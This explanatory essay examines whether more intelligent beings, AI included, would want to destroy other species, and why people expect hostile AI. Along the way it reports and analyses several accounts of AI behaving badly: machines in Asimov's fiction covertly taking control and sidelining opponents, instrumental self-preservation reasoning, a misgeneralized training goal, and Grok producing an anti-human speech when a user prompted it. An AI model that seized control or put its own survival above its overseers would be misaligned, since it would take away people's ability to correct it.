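# Would intelligent beings want to destroy other species? The evidence, and the part fear of the unknown plays in expecting hostile AI

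## What the question asks

Fiction, debates about alien life and, especially today, arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the expectation that a more intelligent species would dominate or destroy a less intelligent one. That expectation raises two questions. What, if anything, would make an intelligent being hostile to other species? And why do so many people expect hostility from a mind they know little about?

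The public usually asks only the first, and bluntly. On 14 September 2026 a user of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, "are you guys (AI) gonna kill us all? If so, why?", according to PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026). Six days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, saying that it and his former employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of extinction by any route, so it doesn't show whether he expects malice, accident or something else.

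Grok first calmly answered no. The user then told it to argue against itself harshly, and it produced a speech that called humans parasites, then an obstacle, then raw material. The speech is not evidence of a motive, because the user asked for it. But contempt, wanting an obstacle gone and a need for materials are different reasons for killing someone, and people confuse them just as easily.

Whether a more intelligent being would want to destroy us is a question about motive, which is easily confused with power. *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (Cashmore, 2026) separates the two in its title. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for AI systems to escape human control in a way that people could hardly reverse: the systems must have the capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must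 deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. The question here concerns only the second condition, propensity.

### Four claims and one dam

Someone who answers "yes, it would destroy us" may mean any of four things.

1. **Inherent hostility.** Intelligence itself contains a will to destroy. Any mind that became clever enough would want other species gone, whatever its origin and whatever else it cared about.
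2. **Evolved hostility.** Evolution installs such a will in the creatures it shapes, because ancestors that got rid of competitors left more descendants. A clever mind with a different origin might lack it.
3. **Destruction as a means.** A mind with no ill will might still destroy another species because doing so helps it to reach some other goal.
4. **By-product harm.** A mind might destroy another species without wanting to and without gaining anything from it, simply through what it does for other reasons.

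Suppose a company dams a river to make electricity. The valley floods, and a small fish that lived only in that stretch of river dies out. An outside observer sees the same event in each of the following stories.

In the story of inherent hostility, the company's engineers want the fish dead because they are very clever. In the story of evolved hostility, their distant ancestors competed with this fish for food. Those who killed it off raised more children, and the engineers have inherited the urge to kill it, though they no longer compete with it. In the story of destruction as a means, a court has forbidden the company to close the dam's gates while the fish lives in the valley, so the company poisons the river. In the by-product story, nobody at the company has thought about the fish. It dies out because it needs fast, shallow water over gravel, and the dam has turned its river into a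 lake.

Two changes to the case show how the stories differ. Suppose someone offers to move every fish, free of charge, to another river where it would thrive. The company that poisons the fish for the sake of its permit would accept, and the company that never thought about the fish would have no reason to refuse. Only the hostile engineers would refuse. Now suppose instead that the court lifts its ban. The company that wanted the permit would stop poisoning the fish, because doing so would no longer serve any purpose, but in the by-product story the fish would still die.

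Neither change shows whether hostility is inherent or evolved, because both sets of engineers want the same thing. To find out, an observer would need equally clever engineers with a different ancestry.

The physicist Stephen Hawking used a similar case in 2015, in answers to the public that Tegmark (2015) reproduces in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. In Hawking's version, the listener doesn't hate ants but is in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. He said the danger from AI "isn't malice but competence". The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026) has a version with a construction crew and an ant hill on the site of a skyscraper.

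Indifference is not always deadly. If the company had built in the next valley, the fish would have lived even if nobody cared about it. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the objection that an indifferent AI might let us live because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill us. The by-product claim therefore also needs the premise that the mind's projects will be large enough to reach the places and resources the other species depends on.

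Domination is also different from destruction. A herder dominates cattle but needs them alive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes both the fear that AI will enslave humans and the fear that it will eliminate them. An argument for one does not automatically support the other.

### The basic terms

Researchers in this debate mostly use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, plan and choose effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it in nearly this sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he describes it as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The definition deliberately leaves out wisdom and goodness. A reader who thinks a truly intelligent being must also be good is using the word to mean more than Bostrom does, and may still agree with him about how any particular being would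 behave.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. The dam company's final goal might be profit, and its instrumental goals might be electricity, the permit and, in one story, the death of the fish.

Here, "drive" means an intrinsic drive, a tendency to seek something for its own sake, as a hungry animal seeks food. Writers on AI sometimes use the word for instrumental goals too, which Bostrom thinks is misleading. Most people file a tax return for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

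Natural selection is the spread of heritable traits that help their bearers leave more copies of those traits. As Cashmore points out, it does not require any organism to want to survive. Selection shapes plants, for example, which have no wishes about their future.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human motives, feelings or character to something that is not human. *AI and the false consciousness trap* (UnHerd, 2026) gives a first-person example of being almost convinced that a troublesome printer bears its owner ill will.

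A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Grok and the other well-known chatbots run on such models.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended, so it was misaligned, though not hostile.

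In this report, a system "wants" an outcome only in the sense that its behaviour still steers towards that outcome when circumstances change. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question.

### What evidence would bear on each claim

The claim that intelligent beings are inherently hostile applies to all minds, so one clear exception would refute it. Animals and humans are poor test cases because they all evolved. If cleverer animals killed more, the cause could be their intelligence or the history of natural selection they share. Intelligent systems with a different origin would be more informative, and AI is the only candidate available. It is an imperfect one, because language models learn from human writing and could pick up human hostility from it.

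Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. He writes that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that intelligence no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. These arguments address whether hostility must come with intelligence, but not how often it would, since intelligence without hostility could be possible but rare. The case against inherent hostility also doesn't depend on Bostrom's thesis. Heylighen rejects the thesis for language models, arguing that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, but he too finds no desire to dominate in them.

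The relevant evidence for evolved hostility is whether animals kill members of other species beyond the needs of food and defence, whether the killers left more offspring, and whether the offspring inherited the tendency. When the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote, in a well-known sentence quoted by UnHerd, that anything that has evolved by natural selection "should be selfish", he was speaking of genes, which behave as if they had interests. That doesn't settle whether animals are hostile, because a selfish gene can build an animal that ignores its neighbours or helps them, if that spreads the gene. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects evolved things to be wary of rivals that exist alongside them and indulgent towards their own descendants, even descendants very unlike themselves. On that view, the same evolved mind could be hostile or generous, depending on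 whether it classed the other party as a rival or a descendant.

A finding about animals would carry over to AI only if something like natural selection had shaped AI as well. Heylighen thinks it has not, because people select AI systems for usefulness, which favors systems that please the user. But Cashmore raises the possibility of a system that modifies its own code to compete for resources and so develops a tendency to preserve itself.

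An investigator can test whether destruction is a means to another end by removing the advantage it brings and watching whether the harm stops, as with the court's ban. If agents with very different final goals take the same harmful step, their situation explains it better than any peculiarity of the agents does. The theoretical case begins with survival. In many situations, an agent is more likely to reach a future goal if it still exists to work on it, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own life. Hawking applied the same reasoning to resources and concluded that humans might have theirs taken away. The wish to survive would lead an agent to destroy another species only if that species stood in the way and destroying it looked better than bargaining with it, avoiding it or leaving it alone. How far this reasoning applies to real AI systems is in dispute.

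To identify by-product harm, one looks instead for destruction that nobody planned or profited from, then asks whether the agent knew about it and how hard it would have been to avoid. Good intentions are weak evidence against this kind of harm, and even real concern for other species may not be enough to prevent it. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* notes that people rally to save pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity. The dam company might likewise have a generous wildlife fund but spend it all on otters, leaving other species unprotected.

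### Why people expect hostility, and what that can prove

The second question has separate evidence, which comes from studying the people who are afraid. Anthropomorphism is one candidate cause, and fear of the unknown, which psychologists can measure, is another. Bostrom illustrates anthropomorphism with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given the alien a human man's tastes, apparently without asking why a giant insect would find her attractive. Someone who expects a superior mind to behave like a conqueror could be making the same mistake with a different human motive.

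The expectation of hostile AI could be true even if it comes from fear of the unknown, because showing where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Judging a claim solely by its origin is an error that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, classes it as a fallacy of relevance. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany introduced the first, and the tobacco industry later used that fact against bans elsewhere. Smoking harms people regardless, and the evidence for the harm doesn't depend on the Nazis' opinions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, uses the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have since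 confirmed the ring.

Boudry means his title, though. He argues that where a belief came from does matter when there is no independent evidence for it. If a friend tells you that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you sensibly stop taking the story seriously, though it remains logically possible. The important question is whether the process that produced the belief responds to the facts.

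Suppose you think there is a one in ten chance that the dam company is hostile to the fish. An angler who distrusts every company tells you that it is. He would have said the same about a harmless company, so his word gives you no reason to change your estimate. An inspector who has read the company's letters also says it is hostile, and she is three times as likely to say so about a hostile company as about a harmless one. Her word raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a one in four chance. If you had raised your estimate because of the angler, learning about his temperament would bring it back to one in ten, but not below.

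Yudkowsky adds two rules of thumb. Technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over the psychology of the people who make them, and people should be especially suspicious of debunking stories about beliefs they already dislike. Both apply here. If a survey showed that most people who fear AI got the idea from films, the number of people who fear it would be weak evidence that it is dangerous. But the argument that an AI might harm people as a means to some other goal would be no stronger or weaker, because it never relied on their fear. Similarly, the angler may be right that the fish is going to die even if the company isn't malicious.

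The rules also protect both people who fear AI and people who don't. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents the prospect of AI destroying humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed. That might explain why many people believe it. But companies that sell AI also gain when customers think it is harmless, and neither belief is false just because it benefits those companies.

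## Rebellious machines in fiction and the first scientific disputes, 1863 to 1970

People expected machines to overpower them long before any machine could learn or plan. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the first warnings to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, followed by warnings from the scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The early writers had no dangerous machine to observe, so they argued from what they knew, such as Darwin's theory, colonial conquest or factory labour, and each based the destroyer's motive on that.

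### Butler's machines, which need no motive

Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In late 1862, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he published an anonymous dialogue for and against the theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life" and then reasoned roughly as follows.

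1. Machines have advanced from the lever to the engines of a great steamship far faster than animals and plants have ever changed.
2. People drive this advance. They keep making machines more powerful and more self-regulating, and self-regulation will do for machines what intellect did for humans.
3. People depend on machines more every day, and more and more of them spend their lives tending machines.
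4. In the end, machines will hold supremacy over the earth and humans will be the inferior race.

Butler's argument doesn't require machines to want anything. He expects future machines to have a better character than ours, free of jealousy and avarice. He thinks they will keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and will treat them kindly because machines will need human help to exist. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* summarises the letter as a prediction that machines would enslave man. Butler does use the language of slavery, but the condition he describes is closer to that of a herder's cattle than to extermination. The letter-writer calls for extermination only of the machines, and wants people to destroy every one of them at once.

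It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He reworked the letter for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people have destroyed their machines. His argument is weakest where it infers that machines will rule people because people depend on them, since people also depend on wheat and are not ruled by it. Butler never explained how a steam engine would acquire goals of its own. But he saw that a species could lose its position without an enemy, through a long series of choices that each seemed useful at the time.

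### The motives in Wells, Čapek and Asimov

H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) is about Martians, not machines, but it is one of the best-known stories of a cleverer species that arrives and starts killing. The Martians come because their planet is cooling and they need a warmer one, and they feed on the blood of living humans. Wells attributes their cruelty to need rather than intelligence, writing that "the immediate pressure of necessity" had sharpened their minds and hardened their hearts. Their destruction is a means to survival, so they would have no reason to come if Mars warmed up and they found other food.

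Wells then asks his readers not to judge the invaders too harshly, because European settlers had waged a war of extermination in Tasmania. He was wrong that no Tasmanians survived, since Aboriginal Tasmanians live there today, but he was right about the violence. The comparison gives readers a reason to expect hostility, since the strong have treated the weak this way before. But the settlers were humans who wanted land. Their example shows that intelligence and technology do not prevent such killing, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

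In Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the company Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial workers out of a substance like living tissue. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Employers use the robots to replace workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. The director's wife pities the robots, and at her request one of the company's scientists secretly makes some of them more like people. The robots revolt. They declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than humans, whom they call parasites, and they kill everyone except one builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

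When the builder in Čapek's *R.U.R.* asks why the robots killed humanity, one tells him to read history, because anyone who wants to be like people must kill and rule. Unlike Wells's Martians, the robots want to rule for its own sake. But they learned this from their makers, so their hostility comes neither from intelligence itself nor from ancestors who competed with humans. People worry that language models could learn hostility from human writing in the same way.

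Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse*, quote the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who reads Čapek's robot as a device for exploring fears about mechanisation, political ideologies and the end of humanity. They also suggest that people's fear of AI may reflect the human history of genocide and subjugation. If so, we can learn a good deal from the play about Europe after the First World War but little about what a manufactured mind would do.

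By about 1940 the American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robots that destroyed their creators. He later wrote that people put hilts on knives so they can hold them safely, and he saw no reason why engineers would build robots with less care. The robots in his own stories obey three built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex".

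Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) partly supports the fear that robots will turn on their makers, which he called the Frankenstein complex. A company has built a few robots with a weakened first law, which forbids them to harm people but lets them stand by while harm happens. One of these robots hides among dozens of identical normal ones. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy them all, and a colleague accuses her of a Frankenstein complex. She argues that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that only the first law keeps a robot obedient. Her view is close to the claim that robots are inherently hostile.

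In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that plan the world's economy quietly take control of it because they judge that this is best for humanity. They arrange minor setbacks for a few people who oppose them. Calvin explains that they look after themselves first because humanity would suffer without them. Their survival is an instrumental goal that serves a benevolent one, so the story depicts domination without hostility.

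The older plot persisted after he objected to it. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a 1962 review of computers in science fiction, describes machines that become conscious and turn on their makers as an early theme, already present in Butler's novel. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that the idea of man-made devices destroying man had always haunted the human race. His examples include Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because an enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. Wiener was interested in the broom, which endangers the apprentice without hating him, unlike the monster, who hates his maker.

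### Turing: control without a motive

Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, discussed the fear of thinking machines only briefly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. Among the objections he considered was one he named "Heads in the Sand", which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought this argument too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He suspected that it came from a wish to believe in human superiority, and that this wish was strongest among intellectuals because they valued thinking most.

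*Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) explains the objection as a fear that thinking machines would dominate humans, and adds that the fear of being supplanted has become a genuine threat since 1950. This misreads Turing, who was rejecting the inference from "it would be terrible" to "it cannot happen", which is as bad now as it was then. He was not promising that thinking machines would be harmless.

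In a lecture from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk in 1951 he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

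Turing inferred from the machines' abilities that they would take control, but he did not say why they would want it. His mention of *Erewhon* suggests one possible explanation, that people might hand over decisions to whatever makes them best, but he did not spell this out.

Turing also replied to Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what we know how to order it to perform. He answered that machines often took him by surprise, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Ten years later, Wiener and the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel disagreed about this point.

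### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. At first he thought the danger came from people. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes his 1950 warning that machines, "though helpless by themselves", could help some people increase their control over the rest.

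By the end of the decade, Wiener had an example of a machine that could outdo its maker. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), based on a lecture, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who held this belief concluded that humans could always step in and change a machine's course, so they dismissed Butler's prediction.

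1. Some machines learn. A checkers program at IBM scored each possible move with numerical weights for such things as the pieces it would gain and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing, went through the record of past games and changed the weights to match what had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it.
2. The designer of such a machine no longer understands many of the stages by which it reaches its decisions.
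3. Machines also work much faster than people. Their operators may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, as a driver may see the wall too late to brake.
4. A machine pursues the purpose that people actually gave it, which may not be the one they had in mind.
5. If people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure in advance that the purpose is the one they really want.

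Wiener took examples from both folklore and industry. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If a bottle factory is programmed only to maximize output, it may bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it.

Wiener also thought it likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. Fighting enough real wars to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity, so its programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

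None of these machines bears anyone ill will, and the harm they do is mostly a by-product. Wiener was making Hawking's point about competence and malice more than fifty years before Hawking. The genie of the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, does not belong among Wiener's tales of literal-minded magic, because he understands what he is doing. The press could also blur the distinction between malice and accidental harm. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping with Wiener's photograph under the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil".

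Wiener also argued from slavery, less convincingly. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he wrote, must often have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master. The Greek, however, had wishes of his own before he was enslaved. A machine whose only goal was to do what its owner asked could in principle be both brilliant and obedient. The argument still supports the more modest point that an owner who cannot judge his servant's advice may end up following it, whatever the servant wants.

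Samuel had written the checkers program himself, and he replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his case:

1. A machine has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
2. The intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by the programmer's rules.
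3. It therefore cannot act until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion as well.

Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and the evidence supported him on the question of will. In a 1959 paper he had reported that it could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours, given the rules, an incomplete list of things to look for and "a sense of direction". Samuel supplied that direction. The program got better at winning but never acquired another goal or any hostility toward him. This is a small piece of evidence against inherent hostility, though a program that could only play checkers had little capacity to develop it.

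But Wiener's main argument does not require the machine to have a will, only a badly chosen purpose and steps that nobody foresaw. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", which are instrumental goals, leave room for both. If the dam company had given a machine the single goal of winning its permit, poisoning the fish could have been one of the machine's subsidiary intentions, even though everything the machine did followed from what the company had put into it.

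Samuel's belief that programmers specify a machine's intentions in advance also fits modern AI systems poorly. It fitted a program whose author had decided what counted as success and which features of the board to measure. Developers now rely much more on training, which can produce goals that nobody specified, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's old place. Samuel's final choice between magic and an illusory human will also leaves out a possibility. Humans acquire many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, and few people conclude that the human will is therefore an illusion. A machine could likewise acquire goals from its training without magic.

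In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker separates the fear that machines will seek domination from the fear that they will pursue badly specified goals, and says Wiener foreshadowed the second. Pinker rejects both. Against the second he objects, among other things, that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be so foolish as to give it control of the universe without testing it. Wiener's partial answer was that nobody can test a war machine in real wars, and that testers who do not understand how a machine reaches its decisions can't be sure what it will do in a situation they did not try.

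Samuel (1962) still held his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", citing the 1960 article as an example. He preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had written that the machine's dangers were not those of "an independent will" but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Yet the 1952 description also fits the bottle factory and the war machine rather well. Samuel overestimated how much the two men disagreed about machines' motives, and underestimated how much they disagreed about whether people would notice their own mistakes in time.

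### Early evidence on public attitudes

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote about people's hostility towards the idea of a thinking machine. His paper "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" appeared in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, alongside Turing's essay and Samuel's work on checkers. Armer believed that negative attitudes were holding back research. He tried to refute some of the arguments behind them, but his stated aim was only to persuade doubters to tolerate the work. He did not poll anyone, so the paper is evidence that researchers felt surrounded by hostility, but not of how many people were hostile.

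Robert Lee's survey provides better evidence. Interviewers put statements about computers to about 3,000 American adults in 1963, and Lee published the results in 1970 as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution" in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, and found two groups. One described the computer as a beneficial tool for science and industry. The other described it as an "awesome thinking machine" that could think as people do, was strange and frightening, and might one day run our lives.

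Lee's two factors were largely independent, so a person's agreement with one was a poor predictor of their agreement with the other. A clerk might be glad that a computer did the payroll and still find it uncanny. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, a later article on Australian opinion, wrongly describes Lee's result as if people held either one view or the other.

The "awesome thinking machine" view was more common among people with less education and among those who were uncomfortable with uncertainty and ambiguity. This is an early sign that fear of thinking machines is related to fear of the unknown, although a correlation cannot show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Few people in 1963 had ever used a computer, and the best chess programs, according to Wiener, played only at a fair amateur level, so the awe probably did not come from what computers had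 achieved.

Lee's statements covered what computers could do and how they made people feel, but not whether a computer would wish anyone harm. Someone who agreed that machines might run our lives could have been imagining Čapek's robots, Asimov's economic planners or an unhelpful bureaucracy. About a decade after Lee's article, the Australians were worried about losing their jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could exercise over their lives.

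## Killing and extinction: what research on animals and human history has found

Butler, Wiener and Samuel argued about machines that nobody had yet built. Animals and people, however, have always killed, and researchers can count the deaths. These counts help test whether intelligence includes a will to destroy and whether evolution produces one.

Most of this research is about animals that kill members of their own species, so it is an imperfect guide to how one species treats another. A chimpanzee that kills a neighbouring chimpanzee gets rid of a rival for the same fruit and mates, and few other species compete with chimpanzees so directly.

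### The killer ape

In 1953 the anatomist Raymond Dart published an essay called "The Predatory Transition from Ape to Man". In the South African cave of Makapansgat he had found thousands of broken animal bones near remains of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans. Dart took the bones for clubs and daggers. He concluded that our ancestors had diverged from other apes by becoming killers, and that humans inherited their cruelty. The American playwright Robert Ardrey popularized the idea in *African Genesis* (1961). Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) opens with a version of it, in which an ape-man learns to use a bone as a weapon and kills a rival with it.

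Dart's theory lost its main support when the palaeontologist C. K. Brain compared the bones in South African caves with the remains that leopards, hyenas and porcupines leave. Brain concluded in *The Hunters or the Hunted?* (1981) that carnivores had collected most of the cave bones. The skull of one young australopithecine has two holes that fit the lower canine teeth of a leopard, so australopithecines were sometimes prey.

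The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued instead, in *On Aggression* (1963), that aggression is an instinct that builds up inside an animal until it finds an outlet. In his view, wolves and other well-armed animals had evolved inhibitions against killing each other, but humans, with weak teeth and no claws, had not needed such inhibitions until they invented weapons. Field researchers soon found that well-armed animals kill their own kind fairly often. Male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, and in the 1970s Jane Goodall's team at Gombe in Tanzania recorded chimpanzees from one community killing the males of another. Researchers also found little evidence that aggression builds up without provocation.

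Lorenz used "aggression" to mean fighting within a species, and never claimed that it makes one species hate another. He pointed out that a lion is no angrier with a buffalo than Lorenz himself was with a turkey in the larder. Ardrey's readers could easily miss the distinction, and "Man the hunter" was still a powerful theme in accounts of human evolution in the 1970s, as a primatologist recalls in *Confessions of a baboon watcher*. Even if Dart had been right about the bones, he would have shown only that our ancestors wanted meat, not that they wanted to destroy other species.

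### Predation, reactive aggression and proactive aggression

A hungry cat stalks a mouse quietly and bites it, while a cat cornered by a dog hisses, arches its back and strikes. Researchers can produce either behaviour by stimulating different parts of a cat's brain with electricity or chemicals. A chapter from the US National Academies links the quiet attack to rewards such as food and the defensive one to unpleasant states such as fear.

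Much of this work concerns the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. According to *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression*, the consensus is that its outer part controls predatory attacks in cats and rats, while areas nearer the middle control attacks on the animal's own species. But the review reports that the outer part also plays a role in unusually violent attacks on an animal's own species. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes experiments in which researchers switched on certain neurons in the outer part of a mouse's hypothalamus, and the mouse attacked if prey was present. The outer part also controls eating, so in a predator's brain, killing is largely part of getting food.

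In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the Harvard primatologist Wrangham (2017) distinguishes reactive from proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is emotional and impulsive. An animal attacks because something has threatened or frustrated it, and it aims to make the threat stop. Proactive aggression is planned and often calm. In an interview with Abraham for *The evolution of human aggression*, Wrangham said its goal might be to kill an infant or take a resource "that happens to have someone in the way".

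Proactive aggression therefore looks much like destruction as a means, but it can also include killing for its own sake. *Honor in the Wild* quotes Wrangham's definition, in which the attacker may be after "an external or internal reward". An external reward might be territory. An internal one would be the satisfaction of the attack, and an animal seeking that would have an intrinsic drive to attack. As with the dam company, we could tell the two apart by taking away the external reward and seeing whether the attacks continued.

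Planned (proactive) and impulsive (reactive) aggression use the same brain regions, with different connections between them. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that selection can therefore change each separately, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. He thinks something similar happened in human evolution. Humans plan killings about as readily as chimpanzees do, while bonobos may not plan killings at all. But he estimates that even bonobos, the gentler of the two apes, show reactive aggression hundreds of times as often as humans do.

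Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that once early humans could talk well enough to plot together, they killed bullies in their own group at little risk to themselves. As a result, he argues, men with violent tempers left fewer descendants over at least 12,000 generations, and people grew tamer. He admits that nobody knows how often such executions happened, and that theorists have not fully worked out when a group would gain by killing its strongest member. If he is right, intelligence made killing safer for the killers, and those killings made people gentler in everyday life. That history fits badly with the idea that greater intelligence simply brings a stronger will to destroy.

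### How often animals kill their own kind

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), Gómez, Verdú and colleagues tried to calculate how much killing to expect from humans, based on their evolutionary relatives.

1. They collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and worked out what percentage of deaths members of the same species had caused. For humans this included war, murder, infanticide and execution.
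2. They placed the species on the evolutionary tree of mammals and tested whether close relatives had similar percentages. They did, with some exceptions.
3. From the position of humans on the tree, they predicted the percentage for our own species.
4. They compared the prediction with records from over 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present.

Killing by members of the same species caused about 0.3% of deaths on average across the mammals studied, and the predicted rate for humans was 2%. Rates in prehistoric bands and tribes were close to that prediction. Rates in many later societies were higher, and those in modern states are lower.

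Gómez and colleagues conclude that humans inherited a propensity for violence, which culture can raise or lower. Their method can't show how much of the inheritance is genetic, because related species also tend to live in similar ways, and the study found more killing in species that, like humans, live in groups and defend territories. The study did not cover the killing of other species.

Comparisons between mammal species offer a rough check on whether intelligence brings violence. Primates kill each other more than most mammals do, but killing is uncommon among whales, which have large brains. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) reports that meerkats had the highest rate, with more than 19% of deaths caused by other meerkats. Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence* quotes the lead researcher, who also found high levels in rhinos, ground squirrels,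 marmots and horses, and did not find lethal violence concentrated in carnivores. This seems to conflict with Wrangham's remark to Abraham that hunting other animals is strongly associated with killing one's own species, though his claim may hold for primates but not for mammals as a whole.

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, object that such totals mix infanticide with the killing of adults. They recorded each kind of aggression separately in 100 group-living primate species, including humans. Infanticide occurred in 65% of them. Adults had killed adults of another group in 22%, and adults of their own group in 19%. Species with one kind of killing tended to have the others, with correlations of about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. But species that often threatened, chased and hit each other were not clearly more likely to kill. Cowl and Shultz (2017) had reported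 that primates with large brains and large groups quarrel more, but these results give no reason to infer that they also kill more. The data record only whether a kind of killing has ever happened in a species, not how often.

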